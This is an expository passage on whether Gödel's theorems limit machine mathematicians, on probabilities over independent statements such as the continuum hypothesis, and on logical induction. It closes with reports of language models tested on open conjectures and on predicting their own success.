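In 1960, Hilary Putnam had already identified the main weakness in the argument that Gödel's theorem shows human mathematicians can outdo any formal system. Gödel's proof shows only that if a formal system F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To establish G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. A theory that described everything a mathematician can prove would be enormously complicated, and the mathematician might be unable to recognise it or tell whether it is consistent. Aaronson considers the argument thoroughly debunked on similar grounds, since mathematicians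 are not absolutely certain that their formal systems are consistent, any more than machines would be.

The possibility of forming ever stronger theories by repeatedly adding Gödel sentences does not show that people can do more than machines. To continue far enough, people must recognise which expressions stand for ordinals. No algorithm can do this in every case, and there is no evidence that people can.

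In his second book on the subject, Penrose tried not to rely on independent knowledge that F is consistent. He argued that if I know my own reasoning is sound, then, assuming I am F, I can conclude that F is sound. David Chalmers replied that assuming I know my own reasoning is sound leads to a contradiction by itself, much as a theory that proves its own reflection axioms is inconsistent. If so, the contradiction is no evidence against my being a machine.

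In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems that the mind can never solve. The theorem does not show which of these is true.

### What a Lean proof depends on

Axioms and abilities separately affect what current AI provers can establish. A neural network proposes a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean accepts or rejects it. Lean's axioms and rules fix which proofs are acceptable, but the network's training and computing time determine which of them it finds. Nobody can read a strategy off such a network's numbers, a point Nesterov (2026) makes about chess in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. He adds that, to his knowledge, no mathematician has tried to submit an article whose proofs strictly follow Hilbert's formal definition of a proof. Lean proofs are formal in this sense, though they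 use a different logic.

A theorem checked in Lean is a theorem of Lean's type theory, usually with three added axioms. The first states that logically equivalent propositions are equal. The second states that related objects become equal in a quotient, such as the remainders after division by 6. The third is a form of the axiom of choice.

In his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, Mario Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent together with, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. Lean sorts its types into an infinite sequence of universes, each of which belongs to the next. One can interpret these universes as stages V_κ for increasingly large inaccessible cardinals κ. Any proof mentions only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. In the other direction, Lean can construct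 a model of ZFC with any given finite number of them. Carneiro analysed Lean 3, but the current version has largely the same type theory.

If Lean is consistent, a prover limited to Lean's axioms will never settle CH. The forcings that make CH true or false are too small to destroy an inaccessible cardinal, so adding finitely many inaccessible cardinals to ZFC leaves CH open. The prover will also never prove that Lean is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More training or computing power cannot change either limit.

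But an AI model that uses Lean is not limited to Lean's built-in axioms. Lean lets users declare new ones, and it can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. The Lean proof about the Laver function, for example, assumes the large cardinal axiom I3. A model can also write proofs for Rocq or Isabelle, which have different logics, or propose an axiom and support it with extrinsic evidence.

A defender of the original claim can reply that the model is itself a program, so, given fixed inputs, an algorithm can list every arithmetical statement the model would ever assert. If all these statements are true, they can serve as the axioms of a sound theory, and by Gödel's theorem that theory leaves some arithmetical statements open. This is correct, but the limit depends on the whole program and everything it reads, including its training data and experimental results, so the argument does not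 show that the agent's starting axioms fix what it can know. The agent also does not need to know which theory describes its output.

The reply also assumes that the agent never asserts anything false. Aaronson points out that no algorithm can infallibly decide which axioms to add, but an AI would only need to be as good as people, who also make mistakes. People hold some mathematical beliefs without proof. Aaronson, for instance, is 99.99 percent confident that e + π is irrational. At most one of e + π, e + 2π, e + 3π and so on can be rational, because any two differ by a multiple of π, and he sees no reason why e + π should be the exception.

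## Spreading probability over the ways of completing a theory

Aaronson's uncertainty about whether e + π is irrational may only reflect that nobody knows what the axioms already imply. A simpler case is an idealised reasoner who knows every theorem of ZFC and is unsure only about independent statements. This reasoner can give CH a probability between 0 and 1, but logic then restricts the probabilities of related statements.

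### Coherent probabilities

Rudolf Carnap began the programme of defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language, but his languages had no quantifiers. Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) defined probabilities for full first-order languages, and Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended his work in 1966.

An assignment P gives each sentence of a language a number that is at least 0. It is coherent over a theory T if:

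- P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ;
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

It follows that P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), and that P(φ) is at most P(ψ) whenever T proves φ → ψ.

A completion of T is a consistent extension of T that settles every sentence in the language of T. For example, the sentences true in any one model of T form a completion. Suppose we pick a completion at random, using any probability measure, and let P(φ) be the probability that it contains φ. Then P is coherent, because every completion contains all the theorems of T, and none contains two sentences that T proves incompatible.

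Conversely, every coherent assignment comes from such a measure. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains a proof that builds the completion step by step:

1. List all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.
2. Add φ₁ with probability P(φ₁), and otherwise add ¬φ₁.
3. At each later step, let ψ be the conjunction of the sentences chosen so far. Add φₙ with probability P(φₙ ∧ ψ)/P(ψ), and otherwise add ¬φₙ.

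At each stage, the sentences chosen so far have positive joint probability, so they are consistent with T. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them, so the whole infinite collection is also consistent with T. The collection contains φₙ with probability P(φₙ), because the probabilities of making each possible sequence of earlier choices and then choosing φₙ add up to P(φₙ).

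### An example with the continuum hypothesis

V = L implies CH, and Martin's Maximum implies its negation. The completions of ZFC therefore fall into four groups, to which a reasoner might give these probabilities:

| Completions in which | CH | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| V = L is true | True | 0.05 |
| CH is true but V = L is false | True | 0.25 |
| Martin's Maximum is true | False | 0.30 |
| CH and Martin's Maximum are both false | False | 0.40 |

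Here P(CH) is 0.30. If the reasoner becomes convinced that V = L is false and learns nothing else, they drop the first group and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.95. P(CH) falls to about 0.26, and the probability of Martin's Maximum rises to about 0.32.

Coherence requires P(V = L) to be at most P(CH), and P(CH) plus P(Martin's Maximum) to be at most 1. The usual argument for such requirements uses bets. Suppose a bet on a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner treats the statement's probability as a fair price. A reasoner with credences of 0.8 in CH and 0.3 in Martin's Maximum pays 1.1 for the two bets. At most one bet can pay out, so the reasoner loses 0.1 if either statement is true and 1.1 if neither is.

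Similarly, someone with credences of 0.4 in V = L and 0.3 in CH will buy a bet on V = L for 0.4 and sell a bet on CH for 0.3. Whenever the first bet pays, so does the second, so this person loses at least 0.1.

Coherence does not restrict P(CH) itself. If ZFC is consistent, it has a completion containing CH and another containing its negation. For any number r from 0 to 1, assigning probability r to the first completion and 1 − r to the second produces a coherent assignment with P(CH) = r.

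Giving every independent statement probability 1/2 does not avoid this choice, because the resulting probabilities are incoherent. V = L and "CH is true but V = L is false" are both independent of ZFC. They cannot both be true, and CH is true exactly when one of them is. If each had probability 1/2, CH would have probability 1, but CH is also independent, so it should have probability 1/2.

### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

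Suppose that PA is consistent, that P is coherent over PA, and that a program can compute P(φ) to any desired accuracy. The program could then compute a completion of PA:

1. List all the sentences, and let ψ be the conjunction of the choices so far, with P(ψ) greater than 0.
2. For the next sentence φ, P(ψ ∧ φ) and P(ψ ∧ ¬φ) add up to P(ψ), so at least one of them is positive. Compute both more and more accurately until one is certain to be positive, and choose φ or ¬φ accordingly.
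3. Continue through the list. Every finite set of choices has positive probability, so the choices are consistent with PA. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0.

An algorithm could decide whether a given sentence belongs to this completion by running the program until it reaches that sentence. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such an algorithm, so no program can compute P.

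The same argument applies to ZFC, but not to every theory. Presburger's theory of addition is complete, so its only coherent assignment gives probability 1 to its theorems and 0 to all other sentences, and a program can compute that assignment.

The idealised reasoner therefore cannot be a program. A program can still approximate some coherent assignments over PA by revising its guesses forever, but there is no general way to tell how close its current guess is.

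### The Gaifman condition

Coherence allows a reasoner to be certain of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, yet doubt that φ(x) is true for every whole number x. The Gaifman condition rules this out by requiring P(∀x φ(x)) to be the limit of P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n)) as n grows.

The condition allows a reasoner to learn general laws from instances. For example, a reasoner considering an endless supply of numbered ravens might give probability 0.1 to "all ravens are black". If the probability that the first n ravens are black falls towards 0.1 as n grows, the law's conditional probability approaches 1 as the reasoner sees more black ravens. If it falls only towards 0.2, the law's conditional probability never rises above 0.5. The other half belongs to completions in which some raven is not black, but every such raven has a non-standard number.

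In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Ng and colleagues call a model separating if, roughly, any two different functions that the language can name differ on some object that it can name. They prove that a reasoner can come to believe every universal law that has a separating model exactly when the reasoner's probability assignment P satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence with a separating model.

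For pure arithmetic, however, the condition removes all uncertainty. If a program never halts, then for each n, PA proves that the program has not halted after n steps. These instances all have probability 1, so the condition also gives probability 1 to "the program never halts". Applying the condition to one quantifier after another gives every true arithmetical statement probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

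In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) use models that all share the ordinary whole numbers and differ only on added empirical predicates, such as "toss x came up heads". They also proved that probability assignments must be harder to define if they give positive probability to wider classes of consistent sentences.

A probability assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition encodes all arithmetical truth, so by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic defines it. No program can approximate it, even one that revises its guesses forever.

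The Gaifman condition also conflicts with giving every consistent sentence a positive probability. PA with ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, so an open-minded reasoner might give ¬Con(PA) a small probability, but the condition requires its probability to be 0.

A weaker requirement is that a program's guesses converge to a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "this program never halts". Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …" then get arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, announced their paper in *New report* (2014).

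To see why, suppose every true statement of this form had a limiting probability of at least 0.01. If such a statement is false, some x has no suitable y, so a program that searches for one never halts. The reasoner becomes certain of this, and the false statement's probability goes to 0. Checking whether the current probability is above 0.005 would then eventually give the right answer for every statement of this form. Computability theory shows that no program can do this, even if it may change its answers finitely often.

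The Gaifman condition for whole numbers does not determine P(CH). CH can be true in a countable transitive model M of ZFC and false in a forcing extension M[G], and both models have the ordinary whole numbers. For any r from 0 to 1, we can therefore satisfy the condition by giving probability r to the completion true in M and 1 − r to the one true in M[G]. P(CH) is then r.

### Priors on sentences

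A prior is an assignment that a reasoner adopts before considering evidence. Hutter and colleagues construct one that satisfies the Gaifman condition. They list the sentences that have a separating model, choose such a model for each, and give the i-th model the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add to 1, and P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true.

Every sentence with a separating model gets a positive probability because its chosen model contributes to it. But no algorithm can carry out the construction, because no algorithm can determine which sentences have models. The probabilities also depend on the order of the list. For example, if the first sentence implies CH, P(CH) is at least 1/2.

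Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, instead builds a theory from random sentences:

1. Draw sentences at random from a simple grammar that makes short ones more likely.
2. Discard any sentence that contradicts those already accepted.
3. Continue forever, and let P(φ) be the probability that φ eventually appears.

A theorem never contradicts the accepted sentences, so it is eventually accepted too. For any other sentence, either it or its negation is eventually accepted, but not both. Starting from the axioms of ZFC gives a prior for set theory in which P(CH) depends on which sentences settle CH and how long they are in the chosen language. A short axiom that implies CH would raise P(CH) even if no set theorist found the axiom plausible.

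Demski also gives a program that approximates this prior. It draws random sentences, spends a limited time searching them for contradictions, and removes a sentence when it finds a contradiction. Each run ends when φ or ¬φ appears, and later runs search for longer. The proportion of runs that end with φ converges to P(φ).

This prior does not satisfy the Gaifman condition, as Demski acknowledges. If the process starts from the axioms of PA, it may draw ¬Con(PA) first, so P(Con(PA)) is less than 1. Yet for each number n, PA proves that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these instances therefore has probability 1 from the start, and checking them never changes the reasoner's confidence in Con(PA).

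*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that samples Turing machines instead of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this variant predicts empirical data less well than Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence of bits by weighing all the programs that could produce it and favouring short ones. The paper's proof is incomplete.

*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes choosing probabilities that score as well as possible when an adversary picks the model. With a logarithmic score that counts only CH, this gives P(CH) = 1/2. If the score counts V = L equally, both get probability 1/2. Since V = L implies CH, the reasoner then gives probability 0 to CH being true and V = L false. The results depend on which statements the score counts and how it weights them.

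### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a reasoner's language can describe the reasoner's own probabilities. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their answer as a loophole in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth.

They add a symbol, Pr, to the language to stand for the actual assignment P. Ideally, P(φ) would lie strictly between two rational numbers a and b exactly when the reasoner is certain that Pr(φ) lies strictly between them. This is impossible, because Gödel's method gives a sentence G equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1". If P(G) is less than 1, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) < 1, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain of G, and therefore certain that Pr(G) < 1, so P(G) is less than 1.

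Christiano and his co-authors therefore require only one direction, that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner is certain that Pr(φ) does. Now let G be equivalent to "Pr(G) < 0.7":

- If P(G) were less than 0.7, the reasoner would be certain of this and hence of G, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were more than 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

So P(G) is exactly 0.7. The reasoner knows Pr(G) to within any margin of error, but is not certain that it equals 0.7.

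The proof that such assignments exist maps each coherent assignment Q to the set of coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement "Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b". By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, some assignment belongs to its own set. The proof does not give a way to compute one, but *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* shows that a program can approximate one in the limit.

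In a theory such as ZFC, these assignments cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition. For each n, the reasoner is certain that Pr(G) is greater than 0.7 − 1/n. The Gaifman condition would make the reasoner certain that this holds for every n at once, and hence that Pr(G) is at least 0.7, so G would have probability 0 instead of 0.7.

The reasoner also cannot be certain that its probabilities satisfy this requirement in general, because that certainty leads to a contradiction. Löb's theorem sets a similar limit on what a theory can prove about itself. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* develops a different approach, in which some self-referential sentences have a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

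### Whether a credence in CH means anything

A bet on CH never pays out unless people come to accept an axiom that settles CH. Even without a payout, there is a case against credences of 0.8 in CH and 0.3 in Martin's Maximum. It is a theorem that at most one of the two bets can win, so the pair is worth at most 1, but these credences value it at 1.1. No similar argument shows that 0.3 is a better credence in CH than 0.6.

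One could instead treat P(CH) as a forecast of whether set theorists will accept an axiom that implies CH. We could eventually check that forecast, but whether they will accept such an axiom is a different question from whether CH is true. Someone who believes CH may still expect set theorists to adopt Martin's Maximum, which implies that CH is false.

Coherence forces the probabilities of CH and its negation to add up to 1, because "CH or not CH" is a theorem of classical logic. This is odd for someone who thinks that CH has no answer. Demski adapts his axioms from Brian Weatherson's work on intuitionistic probability, where the two probabilities add up to P(CH or not CH), which can be less than 1. With intuitionistic probability, a follower of Feferman could give CH 0.2, its negation 0.3 and "CH or not CH" 0.5.

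Another possibility is to assign CH no credence, not even zero. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, defends such gaps for propositions about non-measurable sets. Consider the hypothesis that a lamp lights exactly when a spinner lands in a non-measurable set A. No measurement of the spinner's position can tell us whether it is in A, so we cannot use the hypothesis to make predictions or test it.

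Li's argument also blocks one way of inferring that CH is false. In 2021 Daniel Hoek argued that every set of possible spinner positions has a chance. If CH is true, no countably additive chance function assigns a chance to every set and chance 0 to each single point, so Hoek's view implies that CH is false. Li replies that a rational person may leave non-measurable sets without probabilities, so we can't learn anything about CH from what credences people should have. By Li's standard, one may also leave CH without a probability, since assuming it yields no new prediction about what any program will do.

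A more radical proposal would extend Solomonoff induction to give CH a role in prediction. The prior would include sequences that programs produce and also sequences that only a mathematical definition specifies, such as "0 if CH is true, otherwise 1". Its supporters compare CH with P versus NP, where an agent has to decide whether to look for a fast method of solving satisfiability even if no accepted theory settles the question.

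Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 0.3 to CH and, independently, 0.01 to the hypothesis that the next bit is 0 if CH is true and 1 if it is false. Otherwise, 0 and 1 are equally likely. The probability of seeing a 0 is then 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.498, and seeing a 0 raises P(CH) from 0.3 to about 0.304. So an observation can count as evidence about CH, but only because the reasoner already gave some probability to a world whose behaviour depends on CH. Evidence about P versus NP does not require such an assumption, because the question is about which programs exist.

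## Forming beliefs with limited computation

A reasoner who spreads probability over the completions of ZFC already knows every theorem, so they are uncertain only about independent statements such as CH. People and computer programs are also uncertain about statements that their axioms settle. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Most people would give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random. ZFC proves which digit it is, and known algorithms would compute it, but nobody has the computing power to find out.

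Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from claims one already accepts. Enough computation would remove this uncertainty about the digit, without any new observations. If ZFC is consistent, no amount of computation from its axioms will settle CH.

Coherent probabilities rule out uncertainty about the digit. If it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because it implies every theorem, so a coherent reasoner must be equally sure of both. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* considers someone who gives probability 0.5 to "the digit is odd" and to "the digit is even" but otherwise follows the usual rules. One of these statements is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that this person will win a billion dollars. A consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it, so they must give winning a probability of at least 0.5, which makes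 their expected winnings at least half a billion dollars.

### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced coherence with a requirement that a program can meet. They describe a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, which has four parts:

- **Theorems.** On day n there is a finite list Dₙ of theorems, and the list grows over time. For example, Dₙ might contain every theorem of ZFC that has a proof of at most n characters.
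- **Prices.** Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Anyone may buy or sell shares at the current price.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which statements to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some polynomial in n.
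- **Worlds.** A world makes every statement true or false in a way that respects "not", "and" and "or". It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. A plausible world may still contradict theorems that have not yet appeared on the list.

A trader's worth in a world is its cash plus the value its shares would have in that world. The trader exploits the market if its worth has a lower bound but no upper bound across all days and the worlds plausible on each day. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

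Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever. A trader can wait until the statement appears on the list of theorems and then buy one share a day. From then on the statement is true in every plausible world, so the trader gains 0.5 a day without risk. A logical inductor's price for this statement must therefore rise towards 1.

### Valuing bets that never pay out

No theorem of ZFC will ever settle a bet on CH, but the definition of exploitation still assigns the bet a value in each plausible world. If a share of CH costs 0.3 and a share of its negation costs 0.5, a trader can buy both for 0.8. In every plausible world, one share is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, so the trader gains 0.2 and can repeat the trade every day at these prices.

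Now suppose V = L costs 0.4 and CH costs 0.3. Each day a trader sells a share of V = L and buys a share of CH, which leaves it with 0.1 in cash. The result depends on the world:

| V = L | CH | Trader's gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.1 |
| False | True | 1.1 |
| False | False | 0.1 |
| True | False | −0.9 |

The trade is risky until the theorem "V = L implies CH" is on the list. After that, the world in the last row is no longer plausible, and the trader gains at least 0.1 a day in every remaining world. A trader that waits for this theorem before starting exploits the market unless the prices change. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, under the criterion a trader can profit from trades between related statements even if neither is ever proved or refuted.

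A trader that only buys CH does not have this advantage. If it buys one share a day at 0.3, then after n days it is ahead by 0.7n in worlds where CH is true and behind by 0.3n in worlds where CH is false. Worlds of both kinds stay plausible forever, so its possible losses have no limit and it does not exploit the market, even if CH is true. The criterion therefore forces the prices of related statements to be consistent with each other, but it does not push the price of CH towards CH's truth value.

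### How to compute the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every list of theorems that a program can generate. Their algorithm sets the prices as follows:

1. List all the efficient traders. To do this, list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and cancel a program's trades on any day when it exceeds its time limit.
2. Give each trader a budget b and scale down any trade that could make it lose more than b in a plausible world. Do this for b = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
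3. Combine the traders into one, giving weight 1/2^(k + b) to the k-th trader with budget b. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
4. On day n, set prices at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n in any world.

The combined trader's total gain is then always less than 1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The last step requires traders to respond continuously to prices. Otherwise, if a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5, a trader could make money at any price by buying below 0.5 and selling at every other price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. For many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the trader buys only statements priced at 1 and sells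 only those priced at 0, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough.

This search is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and it also cannot prioritize the statements that matter for a particular decision.

### Anticipating theorems

Most results about logical inductors concern statements that the axioms settle. Suppose an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, whose proofs may be extremely long. Then the price of φₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ does not appear until much later. If the price were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect the gain and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy might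 come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

Some sequences of positions in pi grow too quickly for anyone to compute the digits in time. If no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out positions in such a sequence where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, then the price of "the n-th of these digits is a 7" on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. This supports the usual judgement that a distant digit has a one in ten chance of being a 7, but nobody has proved that the digits of pi are unpredictable in this sense. The theorem also does not determine the price for any particular digit on any particular day.

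*Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction in games between programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove, within a fixed amount of computation, that its opponent will cooperate. With a logical inductor, a program could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while still looking for a proof.

### What is proved about independent statements

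The price of every statement converges, including the price of CH. Suppose the price of CH fell below 0.3 infinitely often and also rose above 0.4 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.3 and sell it the next time the price was above 0.4. It would gain at least 0.1 each time, and it would never hold more than one share, so it would exploit the market. (The actual proof makes the trader buy and sell gradually, to keep its strategy continuous.)

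The limiting prices are coherent, so they define a probability measure on the completions of ZFC. A program can compute each day's prices but not their limits. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) looked for coherent probabilities over arithmetic that are as easy to describe as possible. They trace the difficulty of earlier systems to the assumption that every model has the same domain, which implies the Gaifman condition. If we drop this assumption and require certainty only about what the axioms prove, a formula of arithmetic can define coherent probabilities, but no program can compute them.

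If ZFC neither proves nor refutes φ, the limiting price of φ lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price went to 0, a trader with a budget of 1 could exploit the market by spending 1/2 on a share of φ when the price falls to 1/2, 1/4 on another when it falls to 1/4, and so on. The trader can never lose more than 1, but it ends up buying infinitely many shares, each worth 1 in the worlds where φ is true, and those worlds always remain plausible. A similar trader that sells shares shows that the limit cannot be 1.

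The limiting price also satisfies a bound that depends on how complicated φ is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, written in a suitable code. Every logical inductor has a positive constant C such that, for every independent φ:

C/2^κ(φ) ≤ limiting price of φ ≤ 1 − C/2^κ(φ)

The lower bound is 1,024 times smaller for a statement whose shortest program is ten bits longer. The theorem does not give a value for C, so it gives no numerical bound for the continuum hypothesis.

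One can also add an axiom without starting again. For example, dividing the price of "φ and Martin's Maximum" by the price of Martin's Maximum gives the price of φ in a logical inductor for ZFC with Martin's Maximum. (The quotient is set to 1 if it exceeds 1 or if the price of Martin's Maximum is 0.) The new price of CH goes to 0.

### What the criterion leaves open

The criterion does not determine which number between 0 and 1 the price of CH approaches. It puts no restriction on the price on any particular day, because a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after all its prices on finitely many days are changed. In the algorithm above, the prices depend on how the traders are listed and weighted, and the criterion gives no reason to prefer one list over another.

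There is also no general way to tell how close a price is to its limit. Suppose a program could take any statement φ and any ε > 0 and compute a day after which, if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε. One could then run two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for an ε and a day after the computed one on which the price is not above 1 − ε. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would determine which statements are theorems, which no program can do.

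The theorems also don't show that the limiting prices of independent statements track the truth. The calibration results (roughly, that 80 percent of the statements priced near 0.8 turn out to be true) apply only to statements that the axioms settle, and only if the frequency of true statements converges. A trader that has made money on theorems can risk more on CH, so methods that predict theorems well have more influence on its price. But no proof from the axioms can show whether those methods are also right about CH.

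Even for arithmetical statements, the limiting probability can be strictly between 0 and 1. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that a logical inductor for PA assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches 1. But its probability for Con(PA) has a limit below 1, and the theorems do not guarantee that this limit is high. The logical inductor therefore violates the Gaifman condition, as does any reasoner that gives every consistent statement a positive probability.

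### Comparison with the universal semimeasure

Solomonoff induction uses a universal semimeasure M to predict sequences of bits. M(σ) is the probability that a universal computer fed random bits produces output beginning with the string σ. The computer may stop producing output after σ, so M(σ0) + M(σ1) can be less than M(σ), which is why M is only a semimeasure. M predicts nearly as well as any computable method because, for each such method, it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the method gives it.

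To compare M with a logical inductor, we can add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … that the axioms do not mention. The string 01101 then stands for the statement "b₂, b₃ and b₅ are true, but b₁ and b₄ are false". Let P(σ) be the probability that the inductor assigns, in the limit, to the statement for σ. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for some constant C > 0, P(σ) > C · M(σ) for every σ. So in the limit, a logical inductor can also learn from observations, and it predicts at least as well as M up to a constant factor.

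The converse is false, because for every constant C some string σ has P(σ) > C · M(σ). Suppose the n-th bit records whether a completion of PA contains the n-th sentence. The probability P gives to the bits describing a completion stays above some fixed positive number, however many bits are included. The same isn't true of M, because a program that tosses coins could then produce a completion of PA with positive probability, which is impossible. The ratio P(σ)/M(σ) therefore has no upper bound.

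P also gives positive probability to the hypothesis that every bit is 1 if CH is true and 0 otherwise, since this is consistent with ZFC. A logical inductor therefore includes the kind of hypothesis that would have to be added to Solomonoff induction for observations to provide evidence about CH. But these theorems are about the limits, which no program can compute, and the constants may be extremely small.

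### Betting only on what can be settled

Some critics of logical induction use "logical uncertainty" only for uncertainty about questions that a known procedure would settle, such as whether a given large number is the product of two primes. They call uncertainty about other questions, such as the twin prime conjecture, "mathematical uncertainty." In their view, logical induction is useful only for logical uncertainty, because most of its theorems concern statements the axioms settle. It also takes its evidence from one formal system, whereas mathematicians have other reasons for their beliefs.

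These critics doubt that mathematical uncertainty matters in practice. Someone trying to read an encrypted message knows a procedure that would decode it but lacks the computing power to run it. The axioms might not settle whether an efficient attack on an encryption method exists. But for practical purposes, a person choosing a method only needs to know whether a program of limited size can break messages of the lengths people use, and a very long computation would answer that.

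They therefore propose opening the market for a statement only after finding a proof that the axioms settle it. The argument against computable rates of convergence does not apply to such statements, because a search for a proof or refutation always ends. The change leaves open the possibility of an algorithm with useful guarantees, though it does not by itself produce better prices. If ZFC is arithmetically sound, the market for CH would never open under this rule, because opening it would require ZFC to prove the false claim that it settles CH.

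"This program halts" is a borderline case. If the program halts, running it proves the claim, but if it runs forever, there may be no refutation, so the market might never open.

One reply is that general statements help to settle particular ones. A program could in principle count the ways to arrange 100 objects one by one, but the general formula n! gives the answer, 100!, almost immediately. The proponents respond that methods for predicting particular results can use general statements without the market having to price them. Beliefs about general statements might also not need to be probabilities, since nobody can settle bets on a statement without a procedure for checking it. It is then unclear what form such beliefs should take.

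A logical inductor does not run randomised algorithms, such as fast tests for whether a number is prime, but its traders can use versions that replace the random choices with pseudorandom ones. Proponents of logical induction expect that true randomness would improve the results only slightly.

Analogies and special cases are harder to describe as trades. In a comment on Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gave the example of someone who is 50 percent confident in a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. They then learn that the formula gives the right area for a flat ring when the height is 0. If they had assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing this test, their confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that if an efficient program can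 turn such reasoning into predictions, a trader can use it. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians rely on can be made that precise.

### Testing AI systems on open conjectures

People can ask an AI system how likely a conjecture is to be true, or how likely the system is to prove or refute it. The chances of proving and refuting a conjecture may add up to much less than 1, even though the probabilities that it is true and that it is false normally add up to 1. Anyone who believes ZFC is consistent should put the chance of settling CH from those axioms at 0, however likely they think CH is to be true.

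*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, all stated in Lean. With a budget of $50 per attempt, the models settled 147, or 30 percent. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, the best model settled 44 percent with a budget of $200 per attempt. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not improve the results on this subset. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention.

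*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) reports a test on 200 randomly sampled conjectures. Over three passes, a model proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, although some failed when another instance of the same model reviewed them. If most of these results are right, a mathematician's conjecture is weak evidence that the statement is true exactly as written. But some counterexamples may use special cases the mathematician did not mean to include, and the conjectures a model can settle may differ from those it cannot.

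In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own success. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving, and state a probability for each. The model then worked on them until September 1, using web searches, numerical calculations and several instances in parallel. The researchers excluded eight problems that already had solutions and five whose wording was unclear or left out a necessary condition.

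The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, or 10.3 percent, although its average stated probability was 61.7 percent:

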